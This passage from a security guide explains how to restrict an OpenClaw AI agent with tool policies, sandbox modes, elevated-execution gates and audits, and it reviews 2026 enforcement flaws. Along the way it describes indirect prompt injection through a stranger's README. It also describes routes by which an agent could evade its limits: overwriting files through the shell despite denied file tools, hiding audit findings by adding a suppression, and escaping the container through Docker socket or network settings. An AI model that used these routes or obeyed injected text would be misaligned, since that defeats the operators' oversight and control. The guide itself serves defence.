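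The `gateway` tool is sensitive even though it can no longer change settings. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that reading the configuration can expose secrets and details of the host. Older versions also let the model change settings, and developers maintained a deny list by hand to protect the dangerous ones. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, reports that the list did not keep up as the number of settings grew. A model following injected instructions could therefore have changed settings that affect how commands run.

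Agents now request changes to settings through another tool, named `openclaw`. In sessions with full access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without approval, while in restricted sessions a person has to approve them. The default deny list doesn't include this tool, but neither does the default allow list. An operator who denies `gateway` to protect OpenClaw's settings should therefore deny `openclaw` as well.

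None of the six denied tools is on the default allow list, so the deny list initially blocks nothing extra. It becomes useful when an operator widens the allow list. For example, if the operator allows a whole group of display tools to get one of them, `browser` and `canvas` stay blocked. But an operator who wants the agent to have a browser must change both lists.

The default sandbox policy is too permissive for an agent that reads material from strangers. OpenClaw advises operators to deny `gateway`, `cron`, `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` to any such agent, but the default allows `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send`. An agent that has read an injected instruction could use these tools to start a subagent to carry it out or to pass it on to another agent. OpenClaw reduces this risk by limiting a sandboxed agent to its own session and those it has started. The reporting agent needs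 neither tool, so its operator should still deny both.

### Tool groups

An entry that begins with `group:` covers several tools. A group may not cover every tool its name suggests, so the last column shows a tool that each group leaves out.

| Group | Main contents | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| `group:fs` | `read`, `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` | `exec`, which can also change files |
| `group:runtime` | `exec`, `process`, `code_execution` | `nodes`, which can run commands on paired computers |
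| `group:web` | `web_search`, `x_search`, `web_fetch` | `browser` |
| `group:messaging` | `message` | `sessions_send` and `conversations_send` |
| `group:automation` | `cron`, `gateway` | `sessions_spawn` |
| `group:openclaw` | Most built-in tools | The shell and the file tools |

The last group, `group:openclaw`, has the most misleading name. An operator might deny it expecting to remove everything built into OpenClaw, but the agent could still run commands and overwrite files. Denying `group:web` may also leave the agent able to visit websites, either through the browser tool or, if the container has a network, with curl.

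Group contents differ between editions of OpenClaw's documentation. One edition lists only `cron` and `gateway` in `group:automation`, while another also includes `plugins` and the `openclaw` tool. The second edition also renames `cron` to `automations`, keeping the old name as an alias. The published lists may also be incomplete. OpenClaw's *Policy rule reference* includes the tools `ls` in `group:fs` and `secrets` in `group:runtime`, but neither appears in the main lists.

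Groups are better suited to deny lists than to allow lists, because an unexpected member of an allowed group gives the agent an ability that nobody reviewed. A strict example configuration from OpenClaw follows this approach for chat agents. It starts from the `messaging` profile and denies the automation, runtime and file groups, along with `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send`.

Denying a group blocks every tool in it, even one the operator has allowed by name. For example, `pdf`, the tool for reading PDF files, belongs to both `group:media` and `group:openclaw`, so denying either group blocks it. An operator who needs `pdf` has to deny the group's other tools by name instead.

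### Tools from MCP servers

An MCP server is a program outside OpenClaw that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. OpenClaw names each of these tools by combining the server's name with the tool's, as in `docs__read_docs`, and filters the tools through the same layers as the built-in ones.

The `coding` and `messaging` profiles allow the tools of every MCP server the operator has configured. In a session without a sandbox, a new server's tools are therefore available immediately unless another rule removes them. A sandboxed session also needs permission in the sandbox layer, which the operator can give with any of these entries:

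- `docs__read_docs` allows one tool.
- `docs__*` allows all the tools of one server.
- `bundle-mcp` allows the tools of all the MCP servers in OpenClaw's settings.
- `group:plugins` allows those tools and the tools of every other loaded plugin.

The first is the best choice for the reporting agent, which might need to read a project's online documentation but has no reason to edit it. The broader entries save work, but they also give the agent any tool that a server's developers add later.

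OpenClaw changes some names, so a deny rule that uses the original name leaves the tool available. For example, it changes the server name "Outlook Graph" to `outlook-graph`, and it may shorten long names or add a suffix to duplicates. Patterns in deny rules also depend on how the server's developers name their tools. OpenClaw's example pattern, `docs__delete_*`, would not block a tool named `docs__purge` that deletes pages.

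If OpenClaw can't load the list of tools from a server that has restrictions, it leaves out that server instead of offering all its tools. Versions before 2026.4.20 had a flaw, recorded in OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.20* (2026), that let some bundled MCP tools be added after filtering, so the rules didn't cover them.

### A worked example

The reporting agent runs on an OpenAI model. Suppose its operator wants it to read files without changing them, and writes the following settings.

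```json5
{
  tools: {
    profile: "coding",
    deny: ["group:automation"],
    byProvider: { openai: { deny: ["group:web"] } },
  },
  agents: {
    entries: {
      reporter: {
        sandbox: { mode: "all" },
        tools: { deny: ["write", "edit"] },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

Ten of the available tools are enough to show the effect: `read`, `write`, `apply_patch`, `exec`, `web_fetch`, `session_status`, `cron`, `browser`, `message` and `docs__read_docs`.

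| Layer | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: `coding` | `browser`, `message` | `read`, `write`, `apply_patch`, `exec`, `web_fetch`, `session_status`, `cron`, `docs__read_docs` |
| Provider profile: not set | Nothing | The same eight tools |
| Global and per-agent policy | `cron`, `write` | `read`, `apply_patch`, `exec`, `web_fetch`, `session_status`, `docs__read_docs` |
| Provider policy | `web_fetch` | `read`, `apply_patch`, `exec`, `session_status`, `docs__read_docs` |
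| Sandbox policy: default | `docs__read_docs` | `read`, `apply_patch`, `exec`, `session_status` |

The default sandbox policy removes `docs__read_docs` because its allow list doesn't include any MCP tools. It would also have removed `cron` and `web_fetch` if earlier layers hadn't already done so. The earlier rules are still useful because OpenClaw applies the global deny list to every session, but the sandbox policy only to sandboxed ones.

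The operator wanted a read-only agent, but two of the four remaining tools can change files.

### Denying the file tools but not the shell

The `apply_patch` tool makes edits described in a patch, a standard format for listing changes to text. In OpenClaw, allowing `write` also allows `apply_patch` on models that support it, but denying `write` doesn't deny `apply_patch`. To block `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`, the operator has to deny each by name or deny `group:fs`, which also blocks `read`.

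The model can also get around these rules through the shell. Because the rules match only tool names, it can ask `exec` to run a Python script that overwrites a source file. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* leaves limiting such effects to the sandbox.

To recognise commands that write, OpenClaw would have to account for the behaviour of every program in the image and every script the model might generate. The kernel only has to check each attempt to open a file for writing.

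Asking a person to approve commands doesn't make the shell read-only either. According to OpenClaw, an approved command can change any file the host or sandbox permits. A person can still reject an obviously destructive command, but would have to read a long script closely to find the one line that changes a file.

OpenClaw's security audit warns when an operator has disabled the writing and editing tools but left `exec` available without a file system that restricts it. The audit's repair option never disables tools, so the operator has to correct this by changing the rules or the sandbox.

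An operator who wants to remove the shell should deny `group:runtime` instead of `exec` alone. Otherwise the agent may keep `code_execution`, a separate tool in the same group.

### Node commands and exact names

OpenClaw has a second deny list, `gateway.nodes.commands.deny`, for the commands that paired devices accept, such as `camera.snap` for taking a photo or `system.run` for running a program. Its entries match only a command's exact name, whereas rules in the tool policy ignore case and accept wildcards.

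The entry `camera.*` blocks none of the camera commands, though an operator used to tool rules might expect it to block them all. Entering `rm` to prevent deletions on a paired Mac also fails, because the node command is `system.run` and `rm` is only part of the text passed to it. OpenClaw's audit checks for entries that look like patterns and warns that they don't match shell text or groups.

The harm from this mistake depends on the command. OpenClaw keeps `camera.snap`, `screen.record`, `sms.send` and several other sensitive commands off until the operator allows them by name, so a deny entry that fails to match one of them usually makes no difference. But `system.run` becomes available once the operator approves a pairing request that includes it. If the operator then tries to block it with `system.*`, the agent can still use it, subject to the device's approval settings.

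The correct entry is exactly `system.run`. To also keep an agent away from personal data on a phone, a user has to list `location.get`, `contacts.search`, `photos.latest` and any similar commands one by one. If the agent doesn't need the devices at all, it is simpler to deny the `nodes` tool too.

### Limits on actions and requesters

Some tools combine harmless and risky actions under one name. The scheduling tool, for example, lets an agent view existing jobs or create new ones, and an ordinary rule has to allow or deny both. The `tools.gatewayPolicy` setting can separate them. An operator could permit the scheduling tool's `status` and `list` actions and leave out `add`, so the agent could view the schedule without changing it.

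This setting is stricter than the ordinary lists in other ways. It rejects wildcards and groups, so each tool needs its own entry. OpenClaw checks the setting again just before execution, after running any hooks, which are custom programs that can alter a request. This late check prevents a hook from turning a permitted request into a forbidden one. Changes to the setting take effect only after the Gateway restarts.

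Another option blocks scheduled jobs that run commands directly but allows those that give the agent a written task. The Gateway inspects the stored job as well as the requested change, because an agent might otherwise edit an existing command job in a request that doesn't mention the job's type. None of this restricts what a command does once `exec` runs it.

Operators can also set different rules for different requesters. A family member writing in a group chat might get fewer tools than the owner, and OpenClaw never lets anyone but the owner use `cron` or `gateway` from a chat. These rules don't help much against indirect prompt injection. When the reporting agent reads a malicious README file, the request for the report still came from the owner, so the owner's permissions apply. According to OpenClaw, the rules don't authenticate other content in the model's prompt.

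### Rules for a read-only agent

The safest version of the reporting agent has no shell. The following settings are adapted from an example in OpenClaw's documentation.

```json5
{
  agents: {
    entries: {
      reporter: {
        sandbox: { mode: "all", workspaceAccess: "ro" },
        tools: {
          allow: ["read"],
          deny: ["group:runtime", "write", "edit", "apply_patch"],
        },
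      },
    },
  },
}
```

The allow list alone limits the agent to one tool, `read`. The deny list protects against later edits to the allow list, such as replacing `read` with `group:fs`. The general profile must also include `read`, as `coding` does. With `messaging`, no tools would remain, and OpenClaw would refuse to start the run.

An agent with only `read` may not be able to list the files in a folder, so the operator might have to supply a list of the repository's files. This is a real inconvenience for an agent whose task is to find missing tests, and it is the main reason to consider keeping the shell. In that case, the tool rules change as follows:

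```json5
tools: {
  allow: ["read", "exec", "process"],
  deny: ["write", "edit", "apply_patch"],
}
```

These rules protect the source code only while `workspaceAccess` is `"ro"`, because under `"rw"` the shell could alter the code despite the three deny entries. Under `"ro"`, the agent can still save its report in the separate sandbox workspace.

Any additional bind mounts need their own `ro` mode, and the operator has to keep elevated execution off for this agent.

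OpenClaw offers `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` to confine unsandboxed file tools to the workspace folder. The setting doesn't apply to the shell. An operator who adds it to the sandboxed agent should check that `read` can still open the repository at `/agent`.

OpenClaw can also put a whole session into a read-only permission mode. It then leaves out the three file-changing tools and refuses calls to `exec`, which has much the same effect as the first configuration. The mode applies only to tools that OpenClaw manages. If OpenClaw hands the work to another agent program, that program may keep its own tools and permission system.

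Operators should test the rules before relying on them. The command `openclaw sandbox explain --agent reporter` shows the sandbox's allow and deny lists and whether they come from the agent's settings, the general settings or the defaults. The operator can then ask the agent to change a harmless file. A refusal is weak evidence that the rules work, because the model may have declined on its own. The operator should look for a log entry identifying the rule that removed the tool or, if the agent has a shell, for the kernel's error when a command tries to write to the repository.

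OpenClaw also provides checks that compare the settings with written requirements, in case someone later loosens the rules. For the first configuration, the operator can use `tools.denyTools` to require every deny list to cover `group:runtime` or particular tools. This check reports an empty list as covering nothing. For the second configuration, the operator can use `agents.workspace.allowedAccess` to require that workspace access stays at `ro`.

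## OpenClaw settings that leave the sandbox or the deny rules inactive

Even if an operator correctly writes all the container settings and deny rules described so far, the agent may still run commands on the host. OpenClaw applies the container settings and some of the deny rules only to sessions that run in a sandbox. Other settings replace a strict rule with a looser one or let a command run outside the container.

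### Why sandboxing is off by default

OpenClaw's sandbox mode can be `off`, `non-main` or `all`, and the default is `off`. With `off`, the agent's commands run on the host, and by default nobody has to approve them. The OpenClaw project calls the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX" because it assumes a single trusted operator. These defaults make sense for a personal assistant, since people install one to work with their own files and programs, which a container would put out of reach, and few would want to confirm every command.

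The defaults are stricter about who can contact the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, on an ordinary installation the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and only listed groups can use the agent.

An older edition of OpenClaw's documentation assumed a single user, but its *Security trust model* now also covers teams whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent can use its tools, so a colleague who can ask for the weekly report can also ask the agent to run a command. OpenClaw doesn't support sharing one Gateway among people who might attack each other. They need separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

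An agent can read unsafe text even when its operator is trusted. A pairing code, for example, doesn't stop it from reading a stranger's README file. OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the language model as a trusted party either, according to an OSV (2026) entry on one of OpenClaw's flaws. Having a single trusted operator is therefore a good reason to let that person run commands on the host, but not to let an agent do so after it has read a stranger's text.

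### Container settings without a mode

The most basic error is to fill in the container settings without setting the sandbox mode. OpenClaw then creates no container, so settings such as no network, a read-only root and an unprivileged user have no effect. The reporting agent's shell has the host's network connection and can change any file that the Gateway's user can change. Reviewers can easily miss the error because every line in the file is correct and only the mode setting is missing.

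Operators can make this error more visible by setting `tools.exec.host` to `sandbox`. OpenClaw then refuses to run commands if sandboxing is off, whereas under the default, `auto`, it runs them on the host. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* treats `sandbox` with sandboxing off as a mismatch to correct, but refusing a command is much less dangerous than running it on the host. The setting covers only the shell, so the file tools still need the correct mode.

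A command-line option can also bypass a correct configuration. A script that produces the weekly report might use `openclaw agent exec`, which normally keeps the configured sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox CLI*, the `--isolated` option, despite its name, skips the inherited configuration and uses defaults that allow full execution on the host. These defaults restrict only the file tools, confining them to one folder.

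### The main session in non-main mode

In `non-main` mode, OpenClaw sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. According to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, the operator can't change the main session's name, and group chats and channels run in containers because they have their own sessions.

This mode suits an owner who wants full access to the host while keeping other people's requests in a container. It doesn't suit the reporting agent, because if the owner asks for the report in the main session, the agent reads the repository's files and runs its commands on the host. The same request in a group chat would run in a container, so an operator who tested the sandbox from the group chat could wrongly conclude that it also covers the weekly report.

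Other people's requests can also end up in the main session. OpenClaw's audit warns when several people's direct messages share that session, and recommends a `session.dmScope` value that gives each sender a separate one. The `session.groupScope` setting can merge group chats into the main session. A merged group would presumably run without a container, even though OpenClaw's page on modes says groups always count as non-main.

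An agent that reads material from strangers needs the `all` setting, because the danger comes from the material, whichever chat the request arrived in.

### Rules that apply only in a sandbox

The sandbox tool policy applies only to sandboxed sessions. If an operator denies `cron` only in `tools.sandbox.tools.deny` and leaves sandboxing off, the rule has no effect. The agent can still create scheduled jobs if its profile includes `cron`, as the `coding` profile does.

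OpenClaw's default sandbox deny list also stops applying when the operator turns sandboxing off. An operator might do this just to unblock one tool, because when the sandbox policy blocks a tool, OpenClaw lists disabling sandboxing as the first of several remedies. Doing so also removes the container and every other rule in the sandbox policy. Allowing the tool in the sandbox policy fixes the problem with much less risk.

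Rules that should always hold therefore belong in the general `tools.deny` list.

### Agent settings that replace general ones

An agent's own `tools.profile` replaces the general profile. If the operator sets `minimal` for all agents but gives a reporting agent `coding` so that it can read files, that agent also gets the shell, web access and scheduling.

Some sandbox settings for an individual agent override the general ones. An agent whose own sandbox mode is `off` runs on the host even if the general mode is `all`. An agent's own sandbox tool policy also replaces the general one, so the operator has to repeat any general rules that the agent still needs. An agent's settings can't override the general `tools.deny` list.

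OpenClaw's guide to multiple agents includes an example of converting a single-agent configuration to the newer format. The old configuration sets the mode to `non-main` and allows four tools in the sandbox, while the new one sets the agent's mode to `off` and has no tool list. The example may only be meant to show the format, but an operator who copied it exactly would move that agent's group chats from containers to the host. Operators can catch such changes by comparing the modes and tool lists line by line after any conversion.

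### Elevated execution and its two gates

Elevated execution runs a command outside the sandbox, on the Gateway's machine or on a paired device if the operator has already directed the agent's commands there. It is meant to let an agent work in a container most of the time and still do an occasional job on the host, such as running a deployment script.

OpenClaw's *Elevated mode* describes two conditions for elevated execution. The operator must set `tools.elevated.enabled` to `true`, and the message's sender must be on the list for that chat service in `tools.elevated.allowFrom`. An agent can have its own versions of both settings, but they can only add restrictions, so the operator can turn elevated execution off for the reporting agent and keep it for another.

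A permitted sender turns the feature on with `/elevated on`, for one message or for the whole session. `/elevated ask` does the same thing as `on`. Both follow the existing approval rules, which by default require no prompt, so a user who chooses `ask` and expects a prompt before each command may never see one. `/elevated full` skips approvals only if the host's rules are already fully permissive.

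The model can also add an option to its `exec` call that requests elevated execution for that command. If an injected instruction causes the model to add the option while working for the owner, the check would presumably pass because the owner is on the sender list. An approval rule might still stop the command.

A `*` in the sender list is a more serious error. An entry such as `discord: ["*"]` approves every Discord sender for elevated execution, though it may look like a rule that only limits elevated execution to Discord. Anyone whose Discord messages the agent accepts can then run commands on the host. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, a catalogue of the audit's findings, rates this as critical and any list of more than 25 senders as a warning.

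Entries should contain a sender's permanent ID. OpenClaw also accepts display names, user names and tags, which people may be able to change, but only if the entry starts with a prefix such as `name:`. GitLab's *GHSA-f6h3-846h-2r8w* (2026) records that earlier versions accepted broader matches than operators intended.

Elevated execution adds no tools, so the sender list has no effect if the ordinary tool policy denies `exec`. Elevated execution should be turned off for an agent that needs a shell but never needs access to the host.

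### The HTTP setting that restores denied tools

The Gateway has a web address, `/tools/invoke`, that is always on and lets another program call a single tool without going through the model. OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API* says that calls pass through the usual tool policy and then a separate deny list of twelve entries, including `exec`, `apply_patch`, `cron`, `gateway`, `nodes` and the tools for starting and messaging other sessions. An earlier version left out the session tools, according to GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026).

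The `gateway.tools.allow` setting removes entries from this deny list. If an operator writes `allow: ["cron"]`, outside programs get the scheduling tool in addition to every tool that was already available, although the operator may expect them to get only that tool. To block more tools, the operator must use `gateway.tools.deny`.

This mistake matters most on a Gateway that uses a shared token or password. OpenClaw treats anyone who has that credential as a full operator, so the owner-only rule for `cron`, `gateway` and `nodes` doesn't stop them. Approval prompts don't apply to these calls either. OpenClaw doesn't list the sandbox tool policy among the layers that apply to these calls, so administrators shouldn't rely on it to block them. A tool in the general `tools.deny` list stays blocked even if `gateway.tools.allow` names it.

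### Containers that keep their old settings

Changing the configuration doesn't change a container that is already running. If an operator discovers that an agent's container has network access and sets `network` back to `none`, the agent can still reach the internet until OpenClaw replaces the container.

The reporting agent works once a week, so OpenClaw would probably remove its idle container before the next report. An agent that answers questions every day could keep its old container. OpenClaw's documentation warns that regular use can keep an outdated container alive indefinitely, despite the seven-day age limit in the sample configuration, so it is safer not to wait for OpenClaw to remove it.

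The `openclaw sandbox list` command shows whether each container matches the current configuration. To replace a container, the operator stops the Gateway, runs `openclaw sandbox recreate` for the agent and starts the Gateway again. `recreate` does not work while the Gateway is running, even with `--force`, which only skips the confirmation prompt. If the sandbox runs on another machine over SSH, recreating it also deletes the remote workspace, so the operator should first copy any files that exist only there.

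### A configuration that looks strict

The following configuration for the reporting agent appears to combine a minimal set of tools with a tightly restricted container.

```json5
{
  tools: {
    profile: "minimal",
    deny: ["write", "edit", "apply_patch"],
    sandbox: { tools: { deny: ["cron"] } },
    elevated: { enabled: true, allowFrom: { discord: ["*"] } },
  },
  agents: {
    defaults: {
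      sandbox: {
        workspaceAccess: "ro",
        docker: { network: "none", readOnlyRoot: true, capDrop: ["ALL"] },
      },
    },
    entries: {
      reporter: { tools: { profile: "coding" } },
    },
  },
  gateway: { tools: { allow: ["cron"] } },
  security: {
    audit: {
      suppressions: [
        { checkId: "sandbox.docker_config_mode_off", reason: "still setting up" },
      ],
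    },
  },
}
```

In practice, the agent has a shell on the host with full network access. The findings in the table come from OpenClaw's catalogue, which isn't presented as complete.

| Line | Intended effect | Actual effect | Audit finding and severity | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `profile: "minimal"` | Agents have almost no tools | The reporting agent's own profile replaces it | `tools.profile_minimal_overridden`, warning | Keep it for the other agents |
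| `deny: ["write", …]` | The agent can't change files | The shell can still change them | `tools.exec.fs_tools_disabled_but_exec_enabled`, warning | Add `group:runtime` |
| `sandbox.tools.deny` | The agent can't schedule jobs | None, because the session has no sandbox | None listed | Move `cron` to `tools.deny` |
| `elevated` | Only Discord users can run commands outside the sandbox | None yet; with a sandbox, every accepted Discord sender could do so | `tools.elevated.allowFrom.discord.wildcard`, critical | Set `enabled` to `false` and delete the `*` |
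| `workspaceAccess: "ro"` | The repository is read-only | None, because there is no container | None listed for this line alone | Set the sandbox `mode` to `all` |
| `docker` | Commands have no network and few rights | None, because there is no container | `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`, warning, hidden by the last line | Set the sandbox `mode` to `all` |
| `profile: "coding"` | The agent can read files | It also gets the shell, web access and scheduling | The same warning as for `minimal` | Add `allow: ["read"]` for this agent |
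| `gateway.tools.allow` | Outside programs can use only `cron` | They get `cron` as well as the tools they already had | `gateway.tools_invoke_http.dangerous_allow`, warning or critical | Delete the line |
| `suppressions` | The audit skips a known issue during setup | The report omits the warning that the sandbox is off | `security.audit.suppressions.active`, information | Delete the entry |

The severity ratings poorly reflect what is currently wrong. The `*` for Discord is rated critical, although elevated execution changes nothing while commands already run on the host. The missing mode disables the whole container but gets only a warning, the same level as a Gateway password with fewer than 24 characters.

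The errors also interact. Adding only `mode: "all"` would give the operator a working container but would also activate the Discord entry. The agent would still have a shell, and any accepted sender on Discord could move the agent's commands back to the host.

With all the corrections, the agent has only the `read` tool, which runs in a container with no network and a read-only workspace. The audit will probably still warn that the agent overrides the `minimal` profile, but this is now harmless because the agent's allow list removes every tool in `coding` except `read`.

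### Checking the sandbox and the configuration

To look for these errors, operators can run `openclaw sandbox explain`, which describes the sandbox for one agent or session, and `openclaw security audit`, which checks the whole installation for risky settings.

For the faulty configuration, `sandbox explain` would show that the session has no sandbox. The command lists the mode in effect, the workspace access, the mounted folders, the sandbox's tool rules, the state of the gates for elevated execution and the settings to change. In `non-main` mode, the operator has to run it for the session that the agent will use, because the result for a group chat doesn't apply to the main session.

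OpenClaw lists only the sandbox layer of the tool policy in this report, so the operator has to check the Gateway's log to find tools that a profile or general rule has removed. The report can show the elevated settings for a chat service, but not whether a particular sender is authorised. `sandbox list` is the better way to check for a container with outdated settings.

The ordinary audit reads configuration and files without contacting the Gateway. Adding `--deep` makes it test the running Gateway and scan the code of plugins and skills, which are add-ons for the agent. Neither version makes the agent attempt a forbidden action, so a clean report doesn't prove that the restrictions work.

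The catalogue lists checks for outdated browser containers but none for the ordinary containers that run the agent's commands. It also has no entry for sandbox tool rules in an installation without a sandbox, so the `cron` rule in the faulty configuration produces no finding.

Operators can suppress findings they have decided to accept. Each suppression names one type of finding and can be limited to findings whose title or detail contains certain words. For example, an operator could hide the harmless profile warning for the reporting agent and still see it for any other agent. A suppression without such a limit hides every finding of that type, including later ones.

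Suppressed findings don't appear in the main report or its totals, but they remain in a separate part of the machine-readable output. The main report also includes a notice that suppressions exist, which nobody can suppress. The notice's severity is only "info", so an automated check for critical findings would miss it. An agent with a shell on the host might also add a suppression itself, since OpenClaw's ordinary approval rules let such a command run without a prompt by default. The audit is therefore more trustworthy if the operator prevents the agent from changing the configuration.

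The audit's `--fix` option repairs very little. The catalogue lists 15 findings as automatically repairable, all of them about file permissions. The option also changes some open group chats to allow lists. It doesn't turn on the sandbox, disable tools, change passwords or alter the Gateway's network settings, so it would repair none of the errors in the faulty configuration. This limit is reasonable because disabling a tool could break an agent that needs it, but operators should run the audit again after using `--fix` and correct the remaining errors by hand.

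### Roles that require a sandbox

All the sandbox settings described so far belong to the agent or the whole installation, so changing either one's settings can move a session back to the host. Teams can now require a sandbox based on a person's role. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes named roles that control which agents people can use, what they can do and whether their new sessions must run in a sandbox. The following example, adapted from OpenClaw's, lets guests use only the reporting agent.

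```json5
gateway: {
  roles: {
    default: "guest",
    definitions: {
      guest: {
        sessions: { others: "none" },
        agents: ["reporter"],
        scopes: ["operator.sessions.read", "operator.sessions.write"],
        sandbox: "required",
      },
    },
  },
}
```

With `sandbox: "required"`, a guest's new session runs in a sandbox even if the agent's mode is `off`. If OpenClaw can't create the sandbox, the session fails instead of running without one. In these sessions, OpenClaw also refuses elevated execution and any setting that would send a command to the Gateway's machine or a paired device.

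OpenClaw records the sandbox requirement before the session first runs, and nobody can remove it from that session later, even by changing the person's role. Subagents inherit the requirement. OpenClaw also prevents guests from starting a run in someone else's session on the host, so they can't avoid the sandbox that way.

Each guest gets a separate sandbox and workspace, whatever the agent's normal sharing settings. If the agent has write access to its main workspace, OpenClaw makes that access read-only in the guest's session. Otherwise, one guest could leave instructions in a file there that the agent would later read while working for another guest.

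The requirement doesn't apply to sessions that already existed, and it depends on a verified identity for each person. An owner who logs in with the Gateway's shared password has no such identity, so a single user gains nothing from the role and has to rely on `mode: "all"` with elevated execution turned off. OpenClaw warns that role restrictions are off without a `gateway.roles` section, and advises a default role with no permissions for installations that need strong protection.

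A required sandbox contains only the session's shell and file tools. OpenClaw lists several other routes that an operator has to close before admitting people who shouldn't have access to the host:

- Code Mode, a feature that runs code written by the model, uses the Gateway's own process by default. The operator should switch it to the QuickJS executor.
- Some models run through other agent programs, such as Claude's command-line program, which use their own tools on the host. The role's model policy can exclude them.
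- Cloud workers receive the agent's shared GitHub identity, so guests shouldn't have access to them.
- A role that can view other people's sessions can read everything in them, including the output of commands. The example above avoids this with `others: "none"`.

OpenClaw describes roles as a way to organise people within one trusted group, so people who might attack each other need separate Gateways even with these routes closed.

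## OpenClaw flaws in which a configured restriction was not applied

In most of the failures described so far, the operator chose the wrong settings and OpenClaw followed them. The operator can fix such a configuration error by editing a file. In an enforcement flaw, the settings are correct but OpenClaw doesn't apply them, and only a change to its code can fix that.

An operator can usually tell a flaw from documented behaviour by comparing what the agent does with the documentation. If the main session runs on the host in `non-main` mode, OpenClaw is working as documented and the operator needs a different mode. If the model can still call a tool listed in `tools.deny`, OpenClaw has a flaw.

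According to GitLab's advisory *OpenClaw* (July 2026), the OpenClaw project trusts logged-in operators, installed plugins and features meant to run commands on the host. It counts their actions as a flaw only if they cross a separate boundary, such as a policy, an allow list or a sandbox.

An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and, usually, its fix. The four advisories below date from 2026, and for each, OSV lists all versions before the fixed one as affected.

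| Restriction that failed | Identifier | Repaired in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the container | CVE-2026-27002 | 2026.2.15 | High (7.7 of 10) |
| Workspace limit on files | GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc | 2026.2.24 | High (8.9) |
| Tool policy | CVE-2026-44998 | 2026.4.20 | Medium (4.8) |
| Protection of settings | GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, also CVE-2026-45006 | 2026.4.23 | High |

A published advisory doesn't mean that anyone exploited the flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" for both the container flaw and the tool-policy flaw. The first assessment is in MITRE's *OpenClaw* (2026), the official record of the container flaw, and the second is in the CVE record behind OSV's entry. CISA made each assessment within a day of the record's publication, so neither rules out later attacks.

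### Dangerous container options

OpenClaw turns an operator's Docker settings into options for the command that creates the container. Up to version 2026.2.14, it did this without checking the settings. A configuration could therefore mount a system folder or the Docker socket, put the container on the host's network, or switch off the seccomp and AppArmor profiles. According to OSV's entry for this flaw, *OpenClaw* (2026), the possible results are theft of the host's secrets or, through the socket, full control of the host.

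The missing check mattered because someone or something other than the operator may have written the configuration. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, found that the code treated every sandbox setting as trusted input from the operator. They point out that a setting could also come from a malicious plugin, a tampered file or an agent able to write settings. An operator could also paste in a configuration from an untrusted source.

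This case is close to a configuration error, because an operator who deliberately mounts the Docker socket gets what the setting describes. It is still a flaw because OpenClaw offered the container as a protection but accepted, from any source, settings that removed that protection. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw itself enforced no isolation and relied entirely on Docker's defaults.

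The repair in 2026.2.15 has three parts:

- OpenClaw refuses dangerous options when it builds the command that creates the container.
- It rejects host networking and the `unconfined` profiles when it checks the configuration file.
- Its security audit reports dangerous Docker settings.

The refusal at creation is the most important of these, because it applies however a setting got into the configuration. It was also a substantial piece of work. The change added 691 lines and removed six, and 208 of the new lines form a module that does nothing but validate sandbox settings. (The it-huset guide dates these refusals to 2026.2.16, but the advisory and the CVE record both give 2026.2.15.)

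The new module used a deny list, and researchers soon found gaps in it. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a sandbox network isolation bypass via docker.network=container:&lt;id&gt;* (2026) records that version 2026.2.23 blocked the host's network but let a sandbox join another container's network. In the same version, some paths containing symbolic links could bypass the mount check, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw's sandbox bind validation could bypass allowed-root and blocked-path checks* (2026).

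The list of blocked folders has also grown. The list that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce covers system folders and the Docker socket. OpenClaw's current documentation adds eight locations in the user's home folder that often hold credentials. The first repaired version apparently would not have stopped an operator from mounting one of those.

### Image loading outside the workspace

The `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` setting limits the file tools to the workspace, but OpenClaw can also open files without a tool call. When the text of a prompt refers to an image, OpenClaw can load it automatically for a vision model. Up to version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw did not apply the workspace limit to this automatic loading in sandboxed sessions.

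Suppose the reporting agent's container also has a folder of scanned invoices, and the operator relies on the workspace limit to keep the agent out of it. The limit would have stopped the file tools from opening the scans, but automatic loading could have sent them to the model, and so to the company that runs it. A rule denying `read` presumably wouldn't have helped, because the model didn't need to call that tool.

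OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the entry for GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc, lists four conditions for the flaw: the sandbox was on, the workspace limit was on, the container included a folder outside the workspace, and the model accepted images. The limit is off by default, so the flaw affected only operators who had added this restriction.

The flaw exposed images but didn't let the agent change anything. It still scored 8.9, higher than the 7.7 for the container flaw, which could lead to control of the whole host. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which flaw matters more on a particular installation.

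Version 2026.2.24 applies the file tools' workspace check to automatic loading. This was one of three repairs to the same limit in a short time:

- Before 2026.2.23, the separate `image` tool ignored the limit, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.23*, an advisory from a company that catalogues software flaws. GCVE (2026) explains that the developers had enforced the limit in the file tools and `apply_patch` but had not passed it on to `image`.
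- Before 2026.2.24, automatic loading ignored it.
- Before 2026.3.2, the `image` tool could still read some mounted files that other file tools would reject, as OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.2* (2026) records.

OpenClaw's documentation now lists `read`, `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` and automatic image loading as covered by the limit. The `image` tool isn't on that list, so an operator who relies on the limit should test that tool too.

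### Tools added after the policy had run

OpenClaw can get tools from bundled MCP servers and from language servers, which analyse source code and communicate through the Language Server Protocol (LSP). Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw filtered its core tools through the policy, then added the bundled MCP and LSP tools without filtering them.

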